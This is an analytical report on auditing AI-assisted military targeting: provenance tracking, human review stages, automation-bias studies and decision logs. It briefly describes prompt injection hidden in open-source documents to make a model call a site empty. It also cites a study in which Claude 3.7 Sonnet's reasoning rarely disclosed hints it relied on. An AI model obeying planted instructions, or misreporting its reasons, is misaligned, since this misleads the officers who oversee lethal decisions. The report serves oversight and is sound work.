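In Tenet's account, the officer who doubted the target had come across it by chance and remembered information placing the arms agency a block away. On 4 May 1999, three days before the bombing, the officer telephoned a colleague at the task force in Naples, and that evening found more information supporting the doubt. The officer then left for training without managing to pass it on, unaware that the building was on the target list. The officer returned on 7 May, learned that the strike was set for that night, and called Naples again, but the aircraft was already on its way. People in Naples understood the officer to mean that the building might not be the headquarters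 but was still a legitimate target belonging to the same agency.

If the officer had been able to attach the doubt to the coordinates on 4 May, everyone using them would have had three days to see it. The officer would not have needed to know who held the target, or whether it was on a list.

A provenance-tracking system would give every item a permanent number and store with each new item the numbers of those it came from. If somebody disputed or withdrew the 2016 photograph of the trade school, software would follow these links forwards, mark the assessment, the record, the summary and the recommendation for review, and alert the people responsible for them. A correction would create a new version linked to the old one, known in PROV as a revision. The system would keep the old version because overwriting it would hide what officers had believed on the day they approved a strike.

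Warnings need these links as much as corrections do. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) issued a notice that an informant on Iraq's supposed mobile weapons laboratories was a fabricator. A presidential commission found in 2005 that, despite the notice, analysts relied on the informant's reporting in the October 2002 national estimate of Iraq's weapons, and Secretary of State Colin Powell used it at the United Nations in February 2003.

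Copies of a target record are harder to correct than the original. Staff paste target details into slides and spreadsheets, and a ship may plan from a copy of the database last updated two days ago, which will still have the wrong coordinates after someone corrects the central record. Each copy should therefore carry the record's permanent number and the time of the copy's last update, and staff should check the current status of the original before anyone approves a strike.

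Too many alerts would also be a problem. One photograph of a naval base might support 300 records, and a corrected caption should not trigger 300 messages. The arrows can help sort the alerts if they show what each item supports. Withdrawing a photograph should stop a target from going forward if the photograph is the reason for thinking that the building is military. If it was only one of several pictures confirming the position of a gate, a note for the next review is enough.

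### Replacing the target database

The Pentagon recognises that its databases do not share information well. Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reports that the unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 calls for standardised target intelligence that everyone can share, and tells forces not to rely on local databases. The doctrine also acknowledges that no single solution has emerged for work done at many levels and in many places at once.

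According to Defense One, the DIA began work in 2018 on MARS, the planned replacement for the official target database, MIDB, and expected to retire MIDB once MARS was fully running in early 2026. In July 2026, however, the Turkish news site Harici, retelling CNN's report on Minab, described official targeting data as still dependent on MIDB. There has been no public sign since then that the DIA has switched MIDB off.

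Part of the reason is that hundreds of applications, some of them old, depend on the data, according to OODA Loop, a technology and security site. The site adds that engineers must test every link and document which source is authoritative for each kind of intelligence. The agency is therefore building MARS to run alongside MIDB during the changeover. This is sensible, but while both systems are running, an analyst could correct the trade school's record in one while planners still read the old label in the other. Until the changeover ends, every correction has to reach both systems, and one of them has to prevail when they disagree.

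Moving the records could also destroy what is left of their history. If engineers copy the entry on the torpedo workshop into MARS and the new system dates it to 2026, a ten-year-old judgment will look new. Engineers should record the copying in the graph as a separate activity and keep the 2016 dates. For many older records, nobody will know which photograph or message an analyst used. The safest course is to label these records "origin unknown" and recheck those for sites near civilians first.

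That would be slow. After relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, American intelligence agencies set out to update several thousand outdated targets there with new images and other intelligence. Manson's sources said updating the critical information took more than a year. MARS should speed up the routine parts of such work, but software can't recover reasons that nobody recorded.

### Summaries that lose their sources

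A language model can remove careful sourcing when it summarizes an assessment. Suppose the 2016 assessment reads, "Probably the depot's torpedo workshop, based on trailers seen in March 2016." A model asked for a short description may write, "The facility repairs torpedoes." This version omits the date, the doubt and the reason, and puts the claim in the present tense.

People also shorten information this way, as the CIA did before the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A model can do this to a thousand target folders in an afternoon, and it can also attach a citation that appears to support a sentence but does not.

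Tests of public AI tools in 2025 often found problems with their sourcing. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters check about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31 per cent of the answers. In a medical test that Kevin Wu and colleagues published the same year, OpenAI's GPT-4o could search the web, but about 30 per cent of its individual statements lacked support from the sources it cited.

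The 2025 rates are a poor guide to Maven today because models have improved greatly since then, and both tests involved the open web, where sources are harder to control than in a closed set of intelligence files. A better test would use several hundred real target folders and have analysts check whether each statement in the summary kept its source, date and caveats. If a model dropped an important caveat from even 2 per cent of its statements, about 18 per cent of ten-statement summaries would lack at least one important caveat, assuming independent errors.

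Maven gives models several ways to take in material with no official history. According to Palantir documentation that CSIS reviewed, one tool lets users work with documents they upload, and another lets them build functions powered by language models without writing code. Maven can also take in detections from other companies' AI systems and pass them to an AI agent for analysis. An uploaded slide may be a third-hand copy of a record that somebody has since corrected. The graph would need to include the uploaded file, the version of the user-built function and the outside system that produced the detection.

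Woodcock and Dorsey argue that integrated screens hide layers of computation and make it hard for operators to question where data came from or how good it is. This is a fair criticism of a screen that shows only a conclusion, but an integrated screen could just as easily show "latest evidence of military use: March 2016" beside the target's name. An officer using eight separate systems would probably have had more trouble finding that date.

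Ordinary software should copy the dates, source numbers and confidence levels directly from the record, so that the model cannot change them. Each sentence in the summary should link to the passage it is based on, and sentences without a link should appear in a different colour. A program can check quite reliably that the passage exists and that any quoted words match. Checking whether the passage supports the sentence is harder, and a person should do it for any statement on which the strike depends.

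A correct citation does not prove that the model relied on the source. Moreau and Missier illustrate the general point with a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painter used the paint but the painting does not derive from it. Similarly, a log can show that a model received twelve documents but not which of them shaped the answer. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the cited evidence is good enough to support the conclusion, and should not treat the citation as an account of how the model reached it.

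### Forged and manipulated data

So far, the evidence has been assumed to be genuine, but an enemy might alter an image, plant a false message or break into a database. Two standard tools, hashes and digital signatures, can expose some of this tampering.

A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel of a photograph produces a completely different hash, and with a modern hashing method, nobody can realistically construct a second file that has the same hash. A digital signature links the hash to an owner. The imagery agency signs the photograph's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

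If the signature on the 2016 photograph is valid ten years later, the file has not changed since somebody with the agency's key signed it. If the agency signed the date and coordinates along with the picture, those have not changed either. Cropping or compressing the picture makes the signature invalid, so the software that makes a working copy has to sign the copy and link it to the original.

A valid signature does not make the content true. The satellite's clock may have been wrong, or a spy may have stolen the key. The photograph may be genuine, but the objects in the yard may have been dummies, like the fake tanks and bridges that Yugoslav forces built to draw NATO's bombs in 1999. A signature also cannot show that somebody left a second, contradictory photograph out of the folder.

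These tools would not have saved the school in Minab. No public account suggests that anybody tampered with its record, so the old military label would have passed every signature check. The tools also do little for old files, because a hash made in 2026 proves only that a file has not changed since then.

Forgery is a greater risk in open sources, which a freshness check needs to find schools and clinics. Most web pages and social media posts carry no signature, and AI has made convincing fake pictures easy to make. An enemy can also hide text in a document that a language model will treat as an instruction, such as an order to describe the site as empty. The system should label such material as unauthenticated and use it to flag doubts for an analyst to investigate, but never as the sole confirmation of a target.

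### Secrets and allies

Some of the people who most need to see a target's sources may not be allowed to see them. The officer who reviews the trade school may not be cleared to see the intercepted message, because knowing that it was intercepted could reveal which radio link American forces can hear. If the system hides the message entirely, the officer can't tell whether two reports both came from it.

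One compromise is to show a source's number, type, date and reliability and hide the rest. The officer would see "source 7, intercepted message, February 2016, building not specified". Software with wider access could also warn that two reports share an origin without revealing what it is. If even this would reveal too much, someone with full clearance would have to examine the hidden part and sign for it by name.

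Allied intelligence makes double counting more likely, because an ally may share a conclusion but withhold its source. Before the Iraq war, Germany's foreign intelligence service would not let American officers directly question an Iraqi informant code-named Curveball. The DIA circulated almost 100 reports from that one informant, whose account of mobile weapons laboratories turned out to be invented. Two allies might also run the same informant or pass on each other's reports, which would look to Washington like separate confirmation. The allies could agree to give each informant a shared code number, but many intelligence services would probably refuse because they guard their informants' identities closely.

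American forces also send target information to allies. NATO allies use Maven, and CSIS describes a feature that helps staff apply the rules on foreign disclosure and automatically sends approved products to partners. The faster American forces share targets, the more copies there will be to correct. A version for allies could omit the secret source but should keep the date of the evidence, the level of confidence and the permanent number. If an American analyst later finds that the torpedo workshop is a trade school, the system can alert every ally that received it as a target.

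## What must human review include to catch a machine's mistakes?

In the invented coastal country, targeting software has recommended a strike on the trade school. An operations officer sees the label "torpedo workshop", a satellite picture with a yellow box around the building, a one-sentence reason and an "approve" button. Nothing looks odd, so the officer approves the strike. A person has reviewed the target in the sense that the officer could have refused, but the screen showed no reason to do so.

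Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI systems increasingly leave people "ratifying outputs" instead of questioning the underlying intelligence. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not help much, because it doesn't specify what the person must look at.

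To catch the mistake, the officer would have needed the evidence behind the label, a specific question to answer about it, enough time, and the authority to halt the strike.

### Four points of review

A rule stricter than today's validation and final approval could require human review at four points, starting when a place first enters the target database. No public American rule sets out reviews this way, so the table shows one workable version.

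| When | Who reviews | What they must see | The question | What they write down | Can they stop the strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry in the database | A second analyst who did not write the assessment | The original images and reports, with dates | What is this place used for, and what else could it be? | Function, confidence level and the likeliest alternative | Yes. Planners cannot nominate an unconfirmed entry |
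| Nomination to a strike list | An analyst and a lawyer who did not propose the target | Recent images, local sources, the no-strike list and the old evidence, all before the software's recommendation | Is it a military target today, and what would show that it isn't? | Their own judgment first, then a reason for any change of mind | Yes. Either can place a hold, which only a senior officer can lift, in writing |
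| Final approval | The commander or a named delegate | The date of the oldest essential evidence, open doubts, waivers and expected civilian harm | Is the evidence good enough for this strike now? | A decision and a reason for each target | Yes |
| Any change after approval | The duty officer, with an analyst if the change affects what the target is | The old and new versions side by side | Would we have approved the target knowing this? | What changed and why the strike may continue | Yes. The strike pauses until somebody answers |

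At the database stage in 2016, a second analyst would have seen the trailers in the yard and asked whether the navy had merely parked them there. The entry might then have read "torpedo workshop or vehicle park". To keep the work manageable, the rule could require a second analyst only for new entries, changes of function and places near civilians.

The nomination review is the most likely to save the school. The analyst would open this month's pictures first and might write "people at the gate on weekday mornings, no naval vehicles, possibly a school". The software's recommendation would appear only after that, because an analyst who reads "torpedo workshop" first will tend to see a depot wall and a works yard in the same pictures.

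The lawyer would ask whether the evidence supports a lawful attack, and would need to see the evidence itself rather than a summary. Both reviewers should be able to place a hold without permission from the officer who nominated the target, especially if that officer writes their performance reports.

A commander can't study the pictures for hundreds of targets, so the commander's job at final approval is to deal with the doubts that reviewers have left open. Unlike a list of green ticks, a note such as "Latest evidence of military use: March 2016; one analyst objects" gives the commander something to decide.

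Reviewers can easily overlook changes made after approval. Moving a strike from midnight to ten in the morning matters little if the target is an empty depot, but it could put children in danger if the target is a school. A different building should count as a new target. At Kunduz in 2015, the crew in effect replaced the approved building with one 400 metres away, and nobody at headquarters treated this as a new decision.

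For a moving target, reviewers may have only minutes to complete the last three reviews, so one person could follow the object while another looks only for reasons to hold fire.

### When people follow bad advice

The case for these details rests partly on experiments in which people receive machine advice that is sometimes wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran one of the largest, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

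People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. After AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent among those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with a little more, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as overconfidence among people who know a little about a subject. The differences are modest, and changing an answer was a mistake only when the advice was wrong.

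Skill at the task itself also mattered. Participants who had identified every aircraft correctly in practice changed their answers after AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had identified none correctly. A target reviewer should therefore be able to read satellite images without the software, a skill that a short course on how AI works does not replace.

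*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much heavier reliance. Participants saw a series of eight pictures, each shown for about two-thirds of a second and marked as containing enemies or civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its mark. Participants said from memory which mark it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot described itself as fallible, and its opinions were random.

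| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its agreement was random and so was no evidence that they were right.

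These participants had committed to an answer before they heard the robot, and most still deferred to it. So it isn't enough for a reviewer to record a first impression before seeing the recommendation. Holbrook and colleagues suggest adding a period of deliberate thought before the advice appears, or showing the advice only on request. They cite a 2021 experiment on planning healthy meals in which Zana Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance with such measures. Participants in that experiment rated the most effective designs worst, which suggests that busy officers would ask to have the delay switched off.

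### Cadets and soldiers

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who more closely resemble the people who would do the reviewing. It compared them with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent.

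Those percentages understate the problem. Kahn and colleagues describe them as covering trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of trials is about what it would be if they had counted every easy round with AI advice, right or wrong. For rounds with wrong advice only, the researchers used a model to estimate that cadets had an 8.3 per cent chance of following it and the public 18.2 per cent, so cadets were still about half as likely to follow it.

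The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. If the AI was right in about half of all trials, they rejected about nine in ten correct suggestions. Many of these "rejections" probably came from people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

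Distrusting or ignoring a machine that is right can also kill people, and Kahn and colleagues use the case of the USS Vincennes as a reminder. In 1988 the ship's crew misread correct data from its combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing" as when it was described as still in testing, while the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. The cadets' response is encouraging if the description is accurate, but an officer who hears that a system is thoroughly tested may also trust it on a question nobody tested, such as whether a depot has become a school.

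The largest military experiment on automation bias found none. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap was wider when the strike would cause heavy civilian harm, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

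This is good evidence against the claim that soldiers automatically defer to machines. But comparing approval rates does not show how often soldiers notice a bad target. People may trust software less than they trust a colleague and still approve nearly everything it proposes. Shereshevsky says this is a single study with clear limitations and calls for more research on when people rely on AI too much or too little.

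Two findings suggest that explanations increase acceptance of a machine's recommendations. According to the abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), "explainable AI" features reduced participants' aversion to the software and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites an earlier civilian experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations whether they were right or wrong. Because an explanation could lead a reviewer to accept a stale target, the screen should also show the best evidence against the recommendation.

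The experiments' results conflict less than they appear to. In the easy aircraft rounds, participants could compare the picture with a guide, and most resisted wrong advice. In the robot experiments, the mark had disappeared, so participants had only an uncertain memory to weigh against a confident second opinion. The tasks differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison, but people probably resist bad advice much better when they can recheck the evidence. An officer who sees only a summary cannot do that, like the participants who deferred to the robot.

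### What volunteers can show about officers

These experiments show that people can abandon a correct judgment because a machine disagrees, but not how often a trained targeting officer would do so. Holbrook and colleagues state that their task was not meant to resemble real military procedures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on reliance, found that about a third of the studies it examined used simulated AI instead of a working system. It also warns that studies of online volunteers give only a general picture of how people decide with AI.

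Even the cadets were students who spent a median of 12 minutes on a survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They had no commander waiting for a target list, no colleagues to consult and no lives at stake. They were probably more careless in some ways than an officer on duty, but also less tired.

Experience gives some protection against following a machine's mistakes. In a 2023 German study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The least experienced were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. These specialists were doing their own job with the image in front of them, so it would be rash to assume that intelligence analysts would not be misled too.

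Errors are also rarer in real use than in the laboratory. The aircraft experiments gave wrong advice about half the time, which keeps people alert. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for particular objects. They missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. If 2 per cent of targets are wrong, a reviewer may see dozens of correct ones in a row and stop expecting errors. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found a similar effect with automation, where people made more errors of overreliance when the machine was consistently accurate.

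The experiment also left out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software raises no alarm. Minab seems closer to this than to the aircraft task. According to published accounts, the record listed the site as "military" from the start, so no reviewer had to be persuaded that it wasn't a school.

Asking officers about their own habits won't establish how well they catch a machine's errors. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed the right people, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, but only about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a study of AI advisers in a military ethical dilemma, no participant reported following the machine blindly, and several said they distrusted a computer's morals. These answers are weak evidence, because hardly anyone would report blind obedience and people who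 rely too heavily on a machine may not know it.

The military could test reviewers by planting errors in the queue. Airport security already does something similar, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Outside exercises, the military would need several safeguards to ensure that planted target records are removed before approval, because a forgotten one could get people killed.

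A test of human reviewers should include plenty of sound targets, because an officer who rejects everything would catch every error but still be useless. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends measuring both how well people catch AI errors and how well they leave correct output alone. It adds that people must be able to tell which decisions are theirs, even when the AI confidently offers to make them.

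Testing should also vary the workload. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) measured how accurately volunteers picked out hostile objects on a simulated radar screen at different workloads, then used the results to divide cases between people and the machine. Its two experiments produced usable data from only 18 and 14 participants, far too few to set a military standard, but the method is sensible. Testers could give reviewers 10, 20 and 40 targets a shift, then set the limit below the workload at which accuracy starts to fall.

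The volunteers classified the objects with a decision tree, a fixed series of questions. Even if they had followed it perfectly, they would have found only 87 per cent of the hostile objects and wrongly marked 4.6 per cent of the harmless ones as hostile. A review therefore needs a good procedure as well as diligent reviewers.

### Twenty seconds

The best-known account of human review in a real war concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published by the Israeli magazine +972, is based on interviews with six intelligence officers. One of them, quoted in Longreads (2024), called human staff a "rubber stamp" and described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was male. The officers said this was the practice early in the war, when the army had approved using Lavender's lists without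 requiring staff to examine the raw intelligence.

Abraham also reported that the army knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. Checking that a target was male would not have caught most of those errors. A male police officer or aid worker whom the software had marked by mistake would pass, because reviewers did not check whether he was a fighter. Giving them more time would not have helped much unless they also checked that.

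The Israeli military disputes this account. It said Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and did not decide who was a militant. Its analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the legal definitions, according to the reply quoted by The Conversation. An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, says the Israeli military has procedural safeguards and encourages critical use of such systems.

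Citing a later Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong and that the results reflected the confidence level commanders had accepted. If so, the most important human decision came before any individual review. A commander who lowers the required confidence puts more doubtful names on the list, and a reviewer who checks only whether each name meets the new standard will let them through.

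Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the two accounts partly agree. In both, software gathers the data first, but they differ on what people do next. The Israeli statement describes what analysts must do, while the sources describe what analysts did, so the accounts could both be true of the same office. Testimony from six officers about one period of the war can't establish the practice everywhere, and a written duty doesn't prove that anyone had time to perform it. Nobody has published logs of what analysts opened and for how long.

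The workload makes the sources' account believable. Abraham reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. Checking them all would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. At 30 minutes each, it would take 18,500 hours, which 58 analysts could complete in two months. Another Israeli source, whom The Conversation quotes from Middle East Eye, said that having a person review every AI-generated target in Gaza was "not feasible at all", but it would have been feasible with that much staff and time. Commanders could also have reduced the workload by striking fewer people.

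Much less is known about American reviewers. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise in 2020 in which an AI program found a decommissioned tank in satellite images. Soldiers confirmed the selection, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. That check was reasonable for a practice range, where everyone knew the tank was a target. In a war, confirming that an object is a tank would not establish whose it is, whether it still works or who lives nearby.

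### An old score for Maven

Articles about Maven often say that it identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. The figures come from Katrina Manson's Bloomberg article, which OODA Loop summarised on 29 February 2024. Tech Brew repeats them in an article about the Iran war and dates them "as of 2024". Manson told Tech Policy Press that the reporting began in about 2023 with a visit to the 18th Airborne Corps, whose analysts supplied the human score. The tests therefore probably date from 2023 or earlier, before US forces used language models in Maven for the war on Iran.

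The 60 per cent figure is out of date because AI has improved greatly since then, but no newer public score has replaced it. The summaries do not distinguish between overlooking tanks and mistaking lorries for tanks, so the figure did not mean that 40 per cent of Maven's proposed targets were wrong. The score also varied with the terrain because Maven had trained mostly on images of deserts.

The score also has little bearing on Minab, because even a perfect detector would have outlined the building without correcting its wrong label.

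### Five hundred hours

Half an hour is reasonable for the nomination review if another analyst has already gathered new images and local sources. The reviewer could spend ten minutes on the new images, ten on the old evidence and ten on the contradictions and the written reason. A thousand targets would take 500 reviewer-hours.

| Pace | Hours of review | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in one day | 500 | 42, each reviewing for 12 hours |
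| 1,000 targets over four weeks | 500 | 3 or 4, working ordinary hours |
| 340 targets a day | 170 a day | 15, each reviewing for 12 hours |
| 1,000 targets an hour | 500 every hour | 500 at work at any moment |

The first row is optimistic, because nobody reads images carefully for 12 hours without a break. At eight hours each, the job would take 63 reviewers. An army could find that many for a day, but many of them would be new to the work. Three or four experienced people could do the same job over four weeks of planning, or six or seven if every target had a second independent reviewer. Adding the two-hour freshness check to a single review would take another 2,000 hours, for a total of 2,500, or about 16 people for four weeks.

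This much review is feasible when the attacker chooses the war's starting date, but not at the target rates near the end of the table. Reviewing 1,000 targets an hour, the Pentagon's reported goal, would take about 1,500 reviewers in three shifts. Without that many, people will have only seconds for each target.

The commander's time is harder to find than the reviewers'. A commander who spent five minutes on each of 1,000 targets would need 83 hours, which is impossible in a day or two. Ten named delegates could each decide on 100 targets in a little over eight hours and refer the most doubtful cases to the commander.

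Giving every target equal time would also be wasteful. Suppose reviewers have 500 hours for 1,000 targets, and 800 of those are plainly military and far from civilians. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 800 would take 200 hours, leaving an hour and a half for each of the other 200. Someone would first have to sort the targets without letting an old label put a school in the quick group. Sorting by distance from homes and age of the evidence would be safer than sorting by the building's recorded use.

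The 30-minute figure is more useful for deciding how many reviewers a war plan needs, or how many targets it can include with the reviewers it has. It would be a poor legal minimum, because an officer can leave a file open for 30 minutes without reading it.

That could limit the pace of bombing, but perhaps by less than critics of AI would like. Shereshevsky is more worried about the number of lawful targets than about automation bias, and contrasts a human process that finds 100 targets a year with software that finds 50 a day. Reviewing 50 a day would take 25 hours, a day's work for three or four people. Careful review might make the strikes more accurate, but it would not give anyone a reason to carry out fewer.

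### AI as the second checker

Software could also do some of the checking, since people get tired, forget what they saw an hour ago and can't read every local website. For similar reasons, supporters of military AI expect tools that identify objects to reduce civilian deaths, although the Australian Army Research Centre notes that military ethicists disagree about whether the tools would.

Medicine offers the best evidence that this can work. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to help read mammograms found 29 per cent more cancers than those without it, and the screen-reading workload fell by 44 per cent. But doctors can confirm a suspected cancer with a biopsy, and developers can train software on thousands of confirmed cases. Armies seldom learn for certain what was inside a building, and no public collection of mislabelled schools exists. Freshness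 checks could build one, since each would show whether an old label was still correct.

Military software has detected things that people missed, but at least one such detection may have led to an attack on civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends killed beside him were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected the claim and never released the results of a second review.

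If the survivor's account is right, the software improved detection but people still died by mistake, because finding a vehicle does not reveal who is in it. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm. That does not show that Maven increased the harm, since the list of strikes it contributed to is secret.

Software could instead search for reasons not to strike, which looks promising in an example with invented rates. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong and human reviewers catch 12 of them. A program that independently flags 70 per cent of wrong targets should catch five or six of the remaining eight. If it also flags 5 per cent of the sound targets, it adds 49 false alarms, which would take 98 hours to recheck at two hours each. Across all 1,000 targets, more than one flag in five would be correct, so officers would have good reason to read them.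 The example assumes that the program does not rely on the same stale record as the reviewers.

Reviewers should reach their own judgment from the evidence before they see the program's findings, because otherwise they may check only what it flagged. They should then see the contradictions the program has found, and either place a hold or explain why each contradiction does not matter.

The program should be able to hold a target but never to clear one, because a false alarm wastes a couple of hours, while a false clearance could lead to the destruction of a school. For the same reason, the screen should not display "no problems found". In the robot experiments, random agreement was enough to make people more confident, and an officer who sees a reassuring message from a well-tested system will probably examine the pictures less carefully. If the program finds nothing, the screen should list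 the sources searched and the date of the newest image, so that the officer can see when the program had nothing recent to check.

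## What should a decision record contain, and who should be able to read it?

Suppose planners mistake a trade school for a torpedo workshop, and a missile hits it during a school day. Investigators then have to find out what each officer saw before approving the strike. If the only surviving document is a target folder marked "approved", they will have to rely on the memories of people who fear blame.

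With a decision record, they would not have to. The trade school's record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Building 14, naval depot. Listed as a torpedo workshop. Version 7 of the database record |
| Data shown, with dates | Intercepted message, February 2016. Satellite image, March 2016. Database record, edited 2022, reviewed 2025 |
| Software | Versions of the targeting software and the language model, with the model's settings |
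| Query | "Summarise the evidence that building 14 is a naval target" |
| Model's output | "Imagery, intercepts and the official database confirm torpedo repair" |
| Recommendation and alternatives | Strike, ranked 41st of 312. Alternatives: hit the depot's fuel pier, or wait two days for new images |
| Warning | 1 December, 18:02: newest evidence of military use is from March 2016, limit is seven days. Target blocked |
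| First reviewer | Analyst A, 3 minutes 40 seconds. Read the summary, did not open the image. "Consistent with the database" |
| Second reviewer | Lawyer B, 9 minutes. "Lawful if this is still a workshop. Is there a newer image?" No reply |
| Waiver | Officer C, 18:51, this target only, valid for 24 hours. "Needed for the opening attack" |
| Approval | Colonel D, for the commander, 19:15. "Supports the objective against submarines" |
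| Later changes | 23:30: strike moved from 01:00 to 10:05. No new review |
| Result | 2 December, 10:05: missile hit the building. 12:40: local media report students killed. 4 December: analysts confirm a trade school |
| Follow-up | Function code changed to 49630. Six other targets with the same evidence on hold |

An investigator could see within minutes that the analyst never opened the photograph, that nobody answered the lawyer, and that Officer C lifted the block anyway. With only the final approval, the investigator would probably have concentrated on Colonel D, who had two reviews and a signed waiver in the file.

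Review times prove little about a single target, since an officer may open a file without reading it. They are more useful across many targets. If one officer signed 300 approvals in 20 minutes, they had an average of four seconds for each.

The system should also keep records of targets that reviewers rejected. If software proposes 1,000 targets and reviewers reject 30, those 30 are some of the best evidence of the mistakes it makes. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Without that check, he said, militaries can't tell whether their tools make things better or worse.

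According to CSIS, Maven users work through a strike in one system, so the software could log each step and fill in much of the record automatically. That log might settle whether Claude generated targets on the first day of the war, as Kane and Chaudhry write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), or only pointed officers to places of interest, as officials have said.

However, Maven's logs will not capture telephone calls or private chats. In March 2025, senior officials including Hegseth discussed imminent strikes in Yemen on the messaging app Signal. The Department of Defense Inspector General later pointed to better training for senior officials as the way to meet record-keeping requirements. A simpler rule for targeting would be that an instruction given outside the system does not count until somebody enters it in the record.

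### Why the model's answer has to be stored

An investigator often can't recover a lost summary by giving the same model the same question. Language models generate text one word or piece of a word at a time, usually by sampling at random from the likely options, so two runs can differ as early as the first sentence.

Turning the randomness off does not fully solve the problem, because computers round their sums. A machine that keeps three digits and adds 0.4 twice to 100 gets 100, since it rounds each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. In a busy data centre, the order of the sums can depend on how many other requests the computer is handling. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may change too.

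The system has to save the model's answer when the officer sees it, because investigators may be unable to reproduce it later. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a model 1,000 times to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, with the randomness turned off, and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the code so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer affected the output, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly. Even then, reproducing an answer exactly requires the same model, software and input. Investigators may have none of these a year later, because Trump has ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and staff change the target database every day.

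The saved answer shows what the model produced, but not why. If an investigator asks the model for its reasons, the reply is more generated text and may leave out what mattered. In a 2025 test, Anthropic's researchers slipped hints into exam questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but an investigator still shouldn't treat a model's account of itself as proof.

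A better method is to change the input and compare the model's recommendations. Investigators could run the trade school's file 100 times unchanged and 100 times without the label "torpedo workshop". To use invented numbers, if the model recommended a strike 94 times with the label and 12 times without it, the label accounted for most of the strike recommendations. The test works even if the model's wording varies between runs, but it requires the original input and preferably the original model. Buyers of military AI could require suppliers to keep each model version available for investigations after withdrawing it from use.

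### Protecting and keeping the log

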